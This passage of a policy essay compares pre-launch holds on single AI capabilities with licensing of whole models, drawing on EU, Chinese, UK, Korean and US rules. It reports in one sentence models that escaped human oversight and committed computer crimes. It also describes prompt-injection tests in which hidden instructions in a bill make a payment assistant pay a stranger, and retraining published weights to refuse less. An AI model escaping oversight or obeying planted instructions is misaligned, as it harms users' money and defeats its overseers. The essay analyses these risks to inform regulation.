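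This step is not available when the functions belong to different companies. One firm may supply the voice, another the phone line and a third the agent that connects them. Each can truthfully say that its product is safe, and if an authority orders one firm to remove its function, the agent may simply use a rival's. A bank or phone company may still be able to stop the final transaction, but the gate on AI capabilities will have failed.

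### Published weights

Filters, tools, buttons and account checks are part of the service around a model. When a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model without any of them, and can train it further so that it refuses fewer requests. The developer can't take the files back, so a post-launch suspension like the one Brazil used against Discord wouldn't work on copies already in circulation.

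A government can try to act before the weights are published, by requiring the developer to test for the capability. After publication, it can penalize people and businesses that use the weights for harm. The British offence of creating an intimate image without consent applies whichever model someone uses, and the EU's new ban on nudification tools applies to more than the largest platforms. To reach a million customers, a service also needs a hosting company, a payment processor and usually an app store, any of which can refuse to deal with it.

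These measures could prevent much of what happened on X, where people with no special skill made images in seconds because the tool was in front of them. Most would not install and run a model themselves to do the same. A capability gate does almost nothing to stop someone who does so on a private computer. It also can't help a country whose citizens download weights that a developer published legally elsewhere. If a capability would let one determined person harm thousands, nobody has a good way to control it once the weights are public.

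### Risks before any release

No one can use WhatsApp usernames to deceive people in India while the feature is switched off on Meta's servers. But a powerful model may be dangerous before the public has access. The developer's staff may use it for months to write code and run experiments, often with access to internal systems that no customer would get. During that time, a hold on release wouldn't stop someone from stealing the weights, an employee from misusing the model, or an AI agent from damaging the systems it works on.

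A long hold might even make matters worse if the developer keeps using the model internally, because the developer benefits from the capability while outside researchers have no chance to find its faults. A developer with a strong enough internal use for the model may also feel little pressure to meet the release conditions.

An authority could extend the conditions to internal use. It could require the developer to report a dangerous capability when its own tests first detect it, protect the weights against theft, log what internal agents do, and withhold risky tools from those agents. The layers around a model also work inside a company, since an engineer can deny an agent internet access whether it serves a customer or a colleague.

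Checking is much harder, however, because nobody outside the developer can observe an internal model without the company's permission or a legal right of inspection. AI Forensics could study Grok because its images were public. Rules of this kind would govern how a company builds and guards its models, as some approval regimes for whole models try to do, and a hold on a single public capability can't replace them.

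## Choosing between a gate on a capability and a gate on a model

A hold on one public capability does not address the risks of a company using the model internally, so some governments want to gate whole models instead. Rules on capabilities and rules on models both already exist, though few make a company wait for permission. China, the United Kingdom and the United States regulate certain functions of a service, and the EU has banned one AI capability. Newer laws and bills focus on the most powerful models.

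### Rules that act on functions

Since 30 November 2018, China's provisions on security assessments have required companies to carry out an assessment before they launch a service that people can use to influence public opinion or mobilise others to act, or add such a function to an existing service. The provisions cover forums, group chats, short video and live streaming, among others. A shopping app that adds live streaming therefore needs an assessment, even if the app raised no concern before. A company must also carry out an assessment when a new technology greatly changes a service's influence or when the number of users rises sharply.

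The company examines how it verifies users' identities, keeps logs and handles illegal content, including in account names. It sends a report to the local internet regulator and the police before the function goes live. Officials review the report and can demand corrections or inspect the company. The provisions don't require written approval, so they impose a notice requirement rather than a hold, though presumably few companies in China would launch over official objections.

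Under a rule like this, the authority learns about a feature in time to act, which the Irish regulator struggled to do with Facebook Dating and Bard. But the Chinese rule serves political control at least as much as safety, since "mobilising others" includes organising a protest. A democracy that borrowed the mechanism would need a much narrower list of functions.

The UK's Online Safety Act leaves more to the company. Before a platform makes any significant change to its design or operation, it must assess how the change would affect the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risks to them. The duty resembles the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, but it also applies to small platforms. The platform keeps a written record and can launch as soon as it has finished the assessment. Ofcom usually sees the assessment only if it asks. It can fine a company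 that skips the assessment up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. When Ofcom opened its investigation of X over Grok, it said this was one of the duties it would check.

This puts little burden on an honest company and delays it by days at most. It may not stop a careless one, because the company makes the first judgment about the risk, as TikTok did with its rewards programme in the EU.

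The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) operates a true gate on medical software, which it regulates function by function. If a hospital program both schedules appointments and looks for tumours in scans, the FDA reviews the tumour detection and generally leaves the scheduling alone. For most AI functions that need authorisation, the company must show that the new function is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The agency aims to decide such applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

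Developers improve AI software by retraining it, and a new application for every update would make that very slow. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make the changes that pass without applying again. For example, if a tumour detector works with scanners from two manufacturers, the plan could allow the company to add a third only if the software finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of that manufacturer's scans. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, would normally need a new application.

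This rule handles changing products better than any other discussed here. It would have suited Naver's AI Tab, which gained new functions within weeks of its review in South Korea. But the FDA's authority over software depends on what the company intends it to do, which the agency judges largely by the company's claims. A general chatbot can comment on a photo of a mole without authorisation if its developer never presents it as a way to diagnose cancer. The same capability may therefore go through months of review in one product and none in another.

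### The EU's ban on one capability

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it covers nudification apps, other AI systems that generate such content, and child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the AI Act's two new provisions. They prohibit selling, putting into service or using a system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

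The wording defines the capability by its output, so it covers a special app, a button on a social network and a chatbot that can also produce that output. It is much narrower than India's demand over Grok, because it excludes pictures of invented people and pictures whose subjects agreed to them.

The EU rule on AI nudification bans apps that have no other purpose, but for a general image editor it works more like a permanent capability gate. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), companies can't put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. An editor with those safeguards can stay available for everything else.

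The law doesn't settle what "adequate" means. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), so companies had to comply before the guidance was final. If testers get one forbidden image from 1,000 attempts, the company can't yet know whether it has broken the law.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Enforcement has barely started, so it is too early to judge the law. But the threat of a large fine had not persuaded most of these sites to leave in advance, although the EU had adopted the ban months earlier. A fine based on turnover deters a company with offices and bank accounts in Europe far more than an anonymous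 operator abroad.

### Rules for powerful models

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but doesn't need approval before release.

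The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, less than half the maximum for nudification. These powers let the Commission suspend a whole model after launch, but they don't create a routine model gate.

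China's filing system for generative AI, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public in China. A company that develops a model for research or internal use doesn't have to file it. But the test for filing is mostly about the model. Under a technical document from February 2024, the test includes at least 500 questions that the system should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The system must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group prevents a system from passing by refusing everything.

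In practice, a company completes the filing before it opens the service to the public. By the end of 2024, Chinese authorities had accepted filings for 302 services. A business that builds on a model that has passed usually needs only a simpler registration with provincial officials. The system therefore uses one model's test results for many services, which saves work but can miss risks specific to one product. Some test questions are political, so passing shows compliance with censorship as well as safety.

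South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines both approaches. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and report the results to the science ministry, if the system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU figure) and meets further criteria for advanced technology and serious impact. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions, regardless of model size. Neither set of duties requires approval before launch. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The privacy regulator can impose far larger fines, so it remains the stronger deterrent.

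### The American bills and the American practice

Members of the US Congress have proposed stricter model gates, but none had become law by early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

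The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

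Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes one of the sponsors, the Republican Celeste Maloy, saying companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. It also promises emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would meet that standard. The objection is fair, because an official who has to interpret the phrase during a crisis may act too late, or may use it against a company the government dislikes.

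Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, and several generations of models would probably appear before then.

Meanwhile, the Trump administration has been gating models without such a law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any intention to create compulsory licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The controls suspended whole models after launch, largely because of concern about their hacking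 ability.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days later. OpenAI chose to accept the delay under government pressure, much as WhatsApp did when it promised to wait in India. The government completed its "voluntary" framework for such releases in August but didn't publish it.

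The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It argues that Congress should require disclosure and access to the courts in those cases, because secret criteria would let a president favour a political ally or a business partner. It has no proof of such favouritism with GPT-5.6, but nobody outside the government and OpenAI can check what, if anything, changed in those 12 days.

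### How the two gates differ

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must do | Must it wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2018 provisions | A new function that can influence or mobilise the public | Assess itself and send a report | No, but officials can demand changes |
| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change to a service | Assess the new risk | No |
| FDA rules | A software function with a medical purpose | Show that it is safe and effective | Usually |
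| EU nudification ban | The ability to make sexual images of real people without consent | Build in adequate safeguards | No |
| EU duties for the largest models | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Test the model and reduce risks | No |
| China's generative AI filing | A service open to the public | Pass content tests and file | In practice, yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ training operations and other criteria, or a high-impact use | Assess and reduce risks | No |
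| MONITOR Act, a US bill | An advanced model | Obtain approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, a US draft | Planned use of a frontier model, even internally | Pass government tests | The government could block it |

A model gate is easier to trigger reliably, because a developer knows how much computation it used and can't avoid the gate by renaming the training run. But computation is only a rough measure of danger. A small model trained on viral genomes might be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels. A capability gate can be tied to the danger itself, but it works only if somebody tests for the capability or notices that a company has added it.

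The two gates also require different tests. To open a capability gate, a company might have to show that its image editor won't undress people. Testers can agree in advance on which requests to try and what counts as a pass. A model gate has to cover everything the model might do. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensing private testers, admits that researchers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". India's 2024 advisory on "under-tested" AI had the same problem. A model gate can avoid this problem only by testing for a short list of dangers and accepting that the model may have others.

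Testing also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says a model gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It argues that direct government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing because only about five companies build frontier models. Capability gates could involve thousands of products, but most would need a simpler test, and an authority that already supervises payments or medical devices could do some of the work.

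A model gate delays everyone who wants the new model. During GPT-5.6's 12 days of limited access, someone who wanted help with a tax form had to wait just like someone who wanted to attack a power station. People could still use older models, so 12 days did them little harm. A 90-day review like the FDA's would do much more harm if a developer releases a better model every few months, since each model could be nearly out of date when it reached the public. A capability gate delays only the people who want that capability, but the delay may last longer because fewer people complain.

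Companies can avoid either gate. A developer can avoid a model gate based on training computation by staying just below the threshold or copying a large model's skills into a smaller one. The EU tries to limit this through guidelines that normally treat a business as the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the original training computation, but many useful or dangerous changes need far less. A company can avoid a capability gate by moving the function to another website, as the gap between X and Grok's own site showed, or by not advertising what a general tool can do.

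The two gates also miss different risks. A capability gate misses skills nobody has thought of, and it generally takes effect too late to govern a model that only the developer's staff can use. A model gate misses whatever changes after the test. For example, a model may pass in March, and its developer may connect it to people's bank accounts in June without changing its weights.

### The case for each, and for using both

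The best reason to gate a capability is that it makes the dispute specific enough to settle. The company knows what it has to fix, testers can check the fix, and the public keeps the rest of the product. A narrow gate also gives a government less room for abuse. An official with power over an entire model can demand unrelated favours before releasing it. If the gate covered only a voice feature, the official would struggle to explain why it must wait until a chatbot changes its political answers. A capability gate can also apply to small models. The nudification business doesn't need a frontier model, so even a perfect licensing system for the five biggest developers would leave most of it untouched.

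The case for a model gate rests on irreversible harms. If a model could help one person kill thousands, a government can't wait to see how people use it, and can't recall the weights once they are public. The gate has to come before publication, and in the worst cases before the developer's own employees get access. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations made a similar request for compulsory, independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. They cited models that had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes. In such incidents, an agent does something nobody asked for, so a rule about which functions customers can buy would not have stopped them.

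Some skills are also too closely tied to useful ones to gate separately, as with the hacking ability of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department could have issued a narrower order if there had been a filter that could isolate that ability well. Without one, the department had to choose between stopping the whole model and accepting the risk.

Using both gates would make sense if each covered different risks. A model gate could apply to a few large developers and test only for catastrophic dangers. The July text of a third US bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), offers a possible boundary. That text, since revised, defined catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Capability gates could cover all less severe risks and apply to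 anyone who offers the function, however small the model behind it.

The two systems could also share work. Evaluators who test a model before release could pass their findings to the authority that supervises payments or online abuse. A change plan like the FDA's could then let the developer update an approved feature as long as each new version passed the same tests.

Two gates could still delay a harmless product twice, and each authority might assume that the other had checked the difficult part. Those risks are worth taking for the few products that raise both kinds of danger, but not for every new chatbot feature.

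### Voice cloning, bill payments and pathogen design

Voice cloning belongs under a capability gate. Freely available programs can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio on an ordinary computer, so a gate based on model size would miss much of the danger. Companies usually offer cloning as a separate function, so they can hold it back without affecting a chatbot's other answers. Cloning also has uses worth protecting, such as giving people with a speech disability a version of their own voice.

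The main release condition could be proof that the speaker consents, for example by reading aloud a random sentence shown on the screen. OpenAI likewise suggested, when it previewed a tool in March 2024 that copied a voice from a 15-second sample, that services verify the original speaker's consent and refuse voices too similar to those of prominent people. Testers could count how often the system accepted a recording as a live speaker. Criminals could still download programs that copy voices, so the gate would mainly stop large services from making fraud easy for people with no technical skill.

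Most of the danger from an assistant that can pay bills comes from its permission to move money. The model may be the same one that drafts emails, and delaying its release would not protect anyone's savings if the developer could add the payment tool a month later. A capability gate at the payment step suits this case much better than a gate on the model. Central banks could run it under their existing powers over payments, as Brazil's did with WhatsApp's payment feature.

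A tester could give the assistant an electricity bill with hidden instructions to send the money elsewhere. The company might have to cap the amount the assistant can spend in a day and ask the user to confirm every new recipient. These limits work even if the model makes a mistake. But a new model could be easier to fool than its predecessor, so the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, preferably under a change plan approved in advance. The gate would also have to cover payments the assistant makes through a browser.

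**A general model that can help design pathogens** needs a gate on the whole model. This skill probably draws on the same biology that helps people develop vaccines, so the developer may not be able to remove it without losing useful knowledge too. A filter on the public service would help, but it wouldn't protect against stolen weights or an employee with unfiltered access. If an epidemic resulted, no later order could undo it.

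Even a very good test result would leave too much risk for the developer to rely on refusals alone. Suppose evaluators make 500 independent attempts to get dangerous help and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). At that rate, someone who made 1,000 similar attempts would succeed about six times. The Chinese pass mark would be far too lenient here, since a model could answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions and still pass.

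The gate should therefore depend first on whether the model has the ability when evaluators remove its safeguards. If it doesn't, the developer can release it normally. If it does, the developer should have to secure the weights, limit internal access and show that several independent safeguards work before offering the model to the public. The developer should not publish the weights at all. Verified researchers could use the biological functions under supervision, while other customers got a filtered version.

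Computation alone would be a poor trigger for this gate, because specialised biology models can be far smaller than general ones. A government could also apply the gate to any model trained on large amounts of data about dangerous viruses, whatever its size. That would bring some university laboratories into a system designed for large companies, and they would need free testing and quick decisions to keep doing legitimate research.

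## Drafting and running a hold on an AI capability

Voice cloning and bill payments suit a capability gate, but a government that wants one still has to write the procedure. The closest working model for a pre-launch hold comes from medicine. Before an American company tests a new drug on people, it files an application with the FDA, which can impose a "clinical hold" that delays the trial or suspends one already under way. The agency can stop some of a company's studies and let the others continue, according to its *IND Application Procedures*. Most software is less dangerous than an untested drug and changes much faster, so a hold on an AI capability needs shorter deadlines, but the steps can follow much the same order.

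### Defining the capability and requiring notice

Suppose the capability is paying bills. A hold that named one product would fail as soon as the company renamed the product, or an agent filled in a checkout page through its browser. The definition should describe the act, for example "starting or completing a payment from a person's account, through any tool, browser or outside program". Brazil's order against Discord did this by covering every equivalent video feature, but it also covered ordinary video calls. The definition therefore needs exclusions, such as small repeat payments to a company the user has already approved. Before adopting the definition, the authority could give several engineers the same 20 sample functions and rewrite the text if the engineers disagree about which ones it covers.

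The authority then needs to know about the launch. If notice is voluntary, companies that want legal certainty give it, as Naver did in South Korea, but a company like DeepSeek does not. Compulsory notice covers both kinds of company, but it adds paperwork and forces companies to reveal their plans. A reasonable compromise is to require notice only for a short list of capabilities set out in the statute.

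Thirty days would be enough for a first look. Facebook gave the Irish regulator only ten days' warning of its dating service. The FDA's *SOPP 8201* provides that an application to run a drug trial takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold. Under this default, an understaffed office can't block a product by leaving the file unread, but it can let a bad one through. That risk is tolerable for bill payments because the authority can still suspend them after launch.

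The notice should include the company's own test results, a list of every way to reach the capability, and proof that the company can switch the capability off in one country without affecting the rest of the service.

### The threshold and the burden of proof

The FDA can put a clinical trial on hold only on listed grounds, and two of them would suit AI: the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or the application lacks the information needed to assess the risk. Google planned to launch Bard without sending Irish officials an impact assessment. Under the second ground, a company would gain nothing by withholding information in this way. On another listed ground, the FDA's commissioner can stop certain less rigorous studies in the "public interest". A law on software should leave that phrase out, because an official could use it against almost anything.

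To impose a hold, the authority should have to describe how the harm would happen and produce some evidence. For instance, it could show that testers hid instructions in an electricity bill and got the assistant to pay a stranger in 6 of 200 attempts. A general worry that fraud may rise, like the one in India's letter to WhatsApp, should not be enough.

The FDA must find a study "clearly deficient" before it can impose a hold over the study's design. According to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, this standard deliberately places a substantial burden on the agency so that it won't impose holds for trivial or easily corrected problems.

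Economists have also studied who should look for the harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a company that must divide its resources between making a product succeed and finding out whether it is harmful, and a regulator that can investigate after launch. In their model, whoever can investigate at lower cost should do most of the investigating, and they think that for digital platforms this is the company. They also expect a regulator to be too cautious, because it cares more about consumers than about profits. They would therefore let the regulator ban a product without proof only when the expected harm is large.

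In their model, rules that lead the regulator to decide efficiently leave the company with no incentive to investigate, since it gains nothing from what it finds. The model covers products that a company can't easily modify, and most AI functions are easier to change than asbestos or lead paint. The incentive problem still matters, though, and a law could reduce it by promising a faster decision to companies that submit complete and honest test results.

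The burden of proof can then shift during the hold. The authority must show a specific risk to impose the hold, the company must show that it has met the conditions to end it, and the authority must justify any extension. Under India's letter, Meta had to do nearly all the persuading from the first day.

Before issuing a clinical hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the applicant, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. An AI regulator should do the same and wait for the answers it has requested, which Brazil's regulator did not do with Discord. A named senior official should sign the order. Under the FDA's internal rules, division directors can impose or lift a hold but can't delegate that power. The Pioneer reported that India's notice cited the approval of "the Competent Authority", which doesn't identify who made the decision.

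### Deadlines that bind both sides

India's hold on WhatsApp usernames had a deadline for the company but none for the ministry. A better timetable for the bill-paying assistant might look like this:

| Stage | Who must act | Suggested deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the launch | Company | 30 days before launch |
| Hold, with reasons and release conditions | Authority | Before those 30 days end; otherwise the company may launch |
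| Appeal | Company | 10 business days after the order |
| Ruling on the appeal | Independent tribunal | 15 days after the appeal |
| Decision on a complete answer | Authority | 15 days after the answer |
| First expiry | Tribunal, if the authority asks it to extend the hold | 45 days after the order |
| Final expiry | Authority | 90 days after the order |

The FDA gives itself 30 days to consider a complete answer to a hold. Fifteen days should be enough for a function that testers can run thousands of times overnight. The FDA's procedure sets no maximum length for the hold as a whole, but a new law should set one. If all the studies in an application stay on hold for a year, the FDA may class the application as inactive.

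If the assistant still fails the test when the hold reaches its final expiry date on day 90, the company should not be allowed to launch just because time has run out. The authority should be able to ask a court for a lasting order, but it would have to prove the failure rather than point to a risk. European privacy regulators face a similar three-month limit on their emergency measures.

The law must also specify when the hold's time limit pauses. Without any pauses, a company can delay its answers until the hold expires, but if every question causes a pause, the authority can extend the hold indefinitely by asking more. Allowing one pause, for one written set of questions, would limit both tactics.

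### Tests and release conditions

By the time the ANPD's board rejected Discord's appeal, the agency was asking for "effective" age checks and preventive risk controls before Discord could restore live video, according to RedeTV!'s *Conselho da ANPD rejeita recurso e mantém suspensas transmissões ao vivo* (2026). It didn't specify how well these safeguards had to work. The agency could have based a more exact test on its own draft guide to reliable age checks. PPC Land notes that it had opened a consultation on that draft in May.

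For the assistant, the order could require that hidden instructions succeed in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 attempts in which the hidden instructions never succeed (3 ÷ 3,000 is 0.1%). The assistant should also have to pay at least 490 of 500 ordinary bills correctly. Otherwise, the company could pass by making it refuse everything. China's content tests for chatbots include a similar safeguard.

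A fixed set of attacks becomes outdated because criminals change methods when the old ones stop working. The authority should also give a few specialists a week or two to attack the assistant however they like. Any attacks that succeed would be added to the fixed set for next time.

The conditions should not change during the hold. Discord complained that Brazil's agency had changed its criterion after suspending the feature, and a company can't fix a product to meet a standard that keeps changing. If the specialists find a serious fault that nobody foresaw, the authority could add a condition, but it should have to publish the reason and let the company appeal.

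### Limited trials during the hold

Laboratory tests won't show how people use the assistant when they are tired, in a hurry or bad at reading bills. The authority could let 1,000 adult volunteers use it during the hold, with a daily spending cap and a promise from the company to refund every wrong payment. WhatsApp's staged release of usernames shows that companies can already open a feature to a small group.

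If each of the 1,000 volunteers made 20 payments, the trial would produce 20,000 payments. If none were fraudulent, the true fraud rate for similar payments would probably be below about 0.015%. But criminals may not bother to attack 1,000 people when they can wait for millions, so a clean trial is better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about crime.

Banks could use the same weeks to adapt their fraud detection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses early access of this kind for AI models that can both cause harm and protect against it. A head start helps only if defenders finish installing their protection before the public release and before attackers obtain a comparable tool. Giving banks access two days before launch would therefore achieve little.

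Trials don't suit every capability. If one misuse could kill many people, nobody could undo the harm, so testers should keep to simulations and secure laboratories.

### Appeal, publication and lifting the hold

An appeal can pause the order until the appeal is decided, as happened with TikTok's feed in Brazil, or leave the order in force, as happened with Discord. If appeals automatically paused the order, a pre-launch hold would be almost useless, since the company could launch just by filing one. It's better to keep the hold in force and decide the appeal quickly. The board of Brazil's data protection agency ruled on Discord's appeal 98 days after the suspension order, which is longer than the entire hold in the timetable above.

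The people who decide an appeal should not belong to the authority that ordered the hold. RedeTV! reported that the rapporteur in Discord's appeal, Iagê Miola, was also the agency's acting president, and that the board voted unanimously. A company has reason to doubt a review by the institution that issued the order, though that doesn't make the decision wrong. The tribunal should also consider whether the hold does any good. *Discord appeals Brazil's livestream suspension, says ANPD lacks authority* (Santiago, 2026) reported Discord's argument that the suspension affected millions of users and did little to curb crime. A tribunal that could check only the procedure would have to ignore that argument.

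The authority should publish the order, its evidence and the release conditions on the day it acts. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. A 30-day wait would be too slow for software, because the company might have fixed the fault by then. The authority can leave out the details a criminal could use, but it should tell the company and the tribunal what it has left out.

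When the company passes, the authority should lift the hold in writing and record whether it found a fault, whether the company fixed it, or whether the concern proved unfounded. TikTok's case shows how easily these questions can go unanswered. In February 2025 the company again asked ANPD to revoke the suspension of its feed for unregistered users or, failing that, to give it ten more business days to prove compliance. It then declared that it had complied, and ANPD's *Voto 6* treated the appeal as having lost its purpose, which left unsettled whether the order was justified.

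The authority can also lift the hold in part, for example by allowing payments of up to $50 while the company works on larger ones. The Brazilian judge made this kind of compromise by letting only adults back into Discord's live video.

### Checks after release and changes to the model

One month after release, the authority should repeat the tests from ordinary local accounts and compare the company's fraud reports with those of banks. A second check after six months would catch safeguards the company had quietly relaxed to reduce complaints. South Korea inspects selected services after its prior reviews, but the authority could check every capability because its list is so short.

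A capability that passed its tests can fail them after the company changes the model. But if every update started a new 30-day wait, companies would put off security fixes. A change plan like the FDA's for medical software would avoid this. The company could release any version that passes the fixed tests and send the results to the authority, which could rerun some of the tests.

A full review should be necessary only if the new version fails, or if the company expands what the assistant can do or who can use it, for example by adding bank loans or opening it to children. With a list of such triggers in the release decision, Naver would have known which additions to AI Tab needed another Korean review.

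### A break-even rule

A hold costs users something every day, so the authority needs a way to decide how long it may last. A hold of T days is worth its cost when

q × d × L > T × B + C

Here q is the chance that the capability is harmful as designed, and d is the chance that the review finds and fixes the fault. L is the harm a faulty version would do before a suspension after launch could take effect. On the other side, B is the expected benefit people lose per day and C is the cost of the review. L has two parts:

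L = daily harm × days until suspension + harm that cannot be undone

This example uses an invented assistant that pays bills, and all its numbers are illustrative. One unit is the benefit people would expect from the assistant in a day, so B = 1. There is a one in five chance that criminals can trick it (q = 0.2), and the review would find and fix half of such faults (d = 0.5). A faulty version would do 10 units of harm a day, and the review costs nothing (C = 0).

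If the authority needs 60 days to suspend the assistant after launch, L is 600, and the left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 600 = 60. The hold is worthwhile if it lasts less than 60 days. If the authority can suspend the assistant in 10 days, L falls to 100 and the limit to 10 days. So an authority that can act quickly after launch has much less reason to hold a product before launch. Requiring a separate off switch for each country may be the least burdensome way to shorten holds.

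Suppose a faulty assistant would also let thieves copy users' bank details on the first day. Suspending the assistant, however quickly, could not get the details back.

| Harm that cannot be undone | Limit if suspension takes 60 days | Limit if suspension takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 days | 10 days |
| 500 | 110 days | 60 days |
| 2,000 | 260 days | 210 days |

As the irreversible part of the harm grows, the speed of suspension matters less. In the first row, the slow authority can justify a hold six times as long as the fast one can, but in the last row only about a quarter longer. This is also why the figure for irreversible harm needs evidence, since an official who may enter any number for it can justify any hold.

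The review's cost matters most for short holds. With C = 10 and a 10-day suspension, there is no time left in the first row, so the authority should let the assistant launch and monitor it.

A hold can pass the rule and still be too long, because testers usually find the obvious faults first. Suppose that 10 days of review would catch 40% of faults and 30 days would catch 50%. If suspension takes 60 days and there is no irreversible harm, the full 30 days pass easily, with 60 units of protection gained against 30 lost to delay. But the last 20 days add only 12 units of protection and lose 20 to delay, so the authority should end the hold after 10 days.

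The rule is close to a result in economics. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, ask when a regulator should block an activity whose effects can't be known until it begins. They conclude that it should do so only if the activity is harmful on average and undoing it later would cost enough. Otherwise the regulator learns more by letting it go ahead. In their basic model the regulator can't learn anything beforehand. If tests can reveal something before launch, as a hold assumes, a short hold can make sense even for a capability that is good on average. If q were only 0.05, the assistant's expected harm of 0.5 a day would be less than its benefit, but a hold of up to 15 days would still be worthwhile if suspension took 60.

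They also warn that a company may deliberately make its activity harder to undo, and mention Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp's. An AI company could similarly build payments so deeply into an assistant that switching them off would break the rest of the assistant, which is another reason to demand the off switch in the notice.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows the inputs very well. The authority can estimate d by giving its testers versions with planted faults and counting how many they find. It can estimate q from earlier notices once it has a few dozen. The benefit of a product that nobody has used is harder to measure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models how long it is best to wait before releasing a powerful AI system, found no public data to support its costs of delay, so it tried a range of values. It also points out that a laboratory weighs its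 own cost of delay, so it may choose a shorter wait than is best for society. The authority should therefore publish its figures and show how the limit changes if each one is doubled or halved.

The rule assumes that holding back one company's product prevents the harm, but Commey argues that withholding delays only those who can't get a comparable tool elsewhere. His baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute in about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders in 1.43 years, so restriction gives these attackers more time with such a tool than defenders get. Release could still be worse, because it also helps unskilled attackers, who might never have found a substitute. For voice cloning, which criminals can already download, the authority should count in L only the harm that the new service would add.

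A hold may also help rivals, as the hold on WhatsApp usernames may have helped Telegram and Signal. If the held company's customers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, L shrinks and may turn negative. If they move to an equally safe one, users lose little, but the held company loses its market, and the rule counts that loss only through B. Where it can, an authority should apply the same test to equivalent products from different companies at the same time.

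Some losses from a hold don't belong in a break-even calculation. Usernames can protect a woman from a stalker who would otherwise have her phone number, and a translation feature may let a minority take part in politics. If a hold restricts speech or private communication, the authority should first have to satisfy the ordinary legal tests for restricting a right, even if the hold passes the break-even rule.

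The rule also doesn't detect bad motives. WhatsApp had to weigh compliance in India against mounting concern about government interference, according to the South China Morning Post. A government that dislikes private messaging can always give a high estimate of fraud. If the numbers are public, the calculation makes such an abuse easier to spot, but a determined minister can still go ahead.

### Staff, access and secrecy

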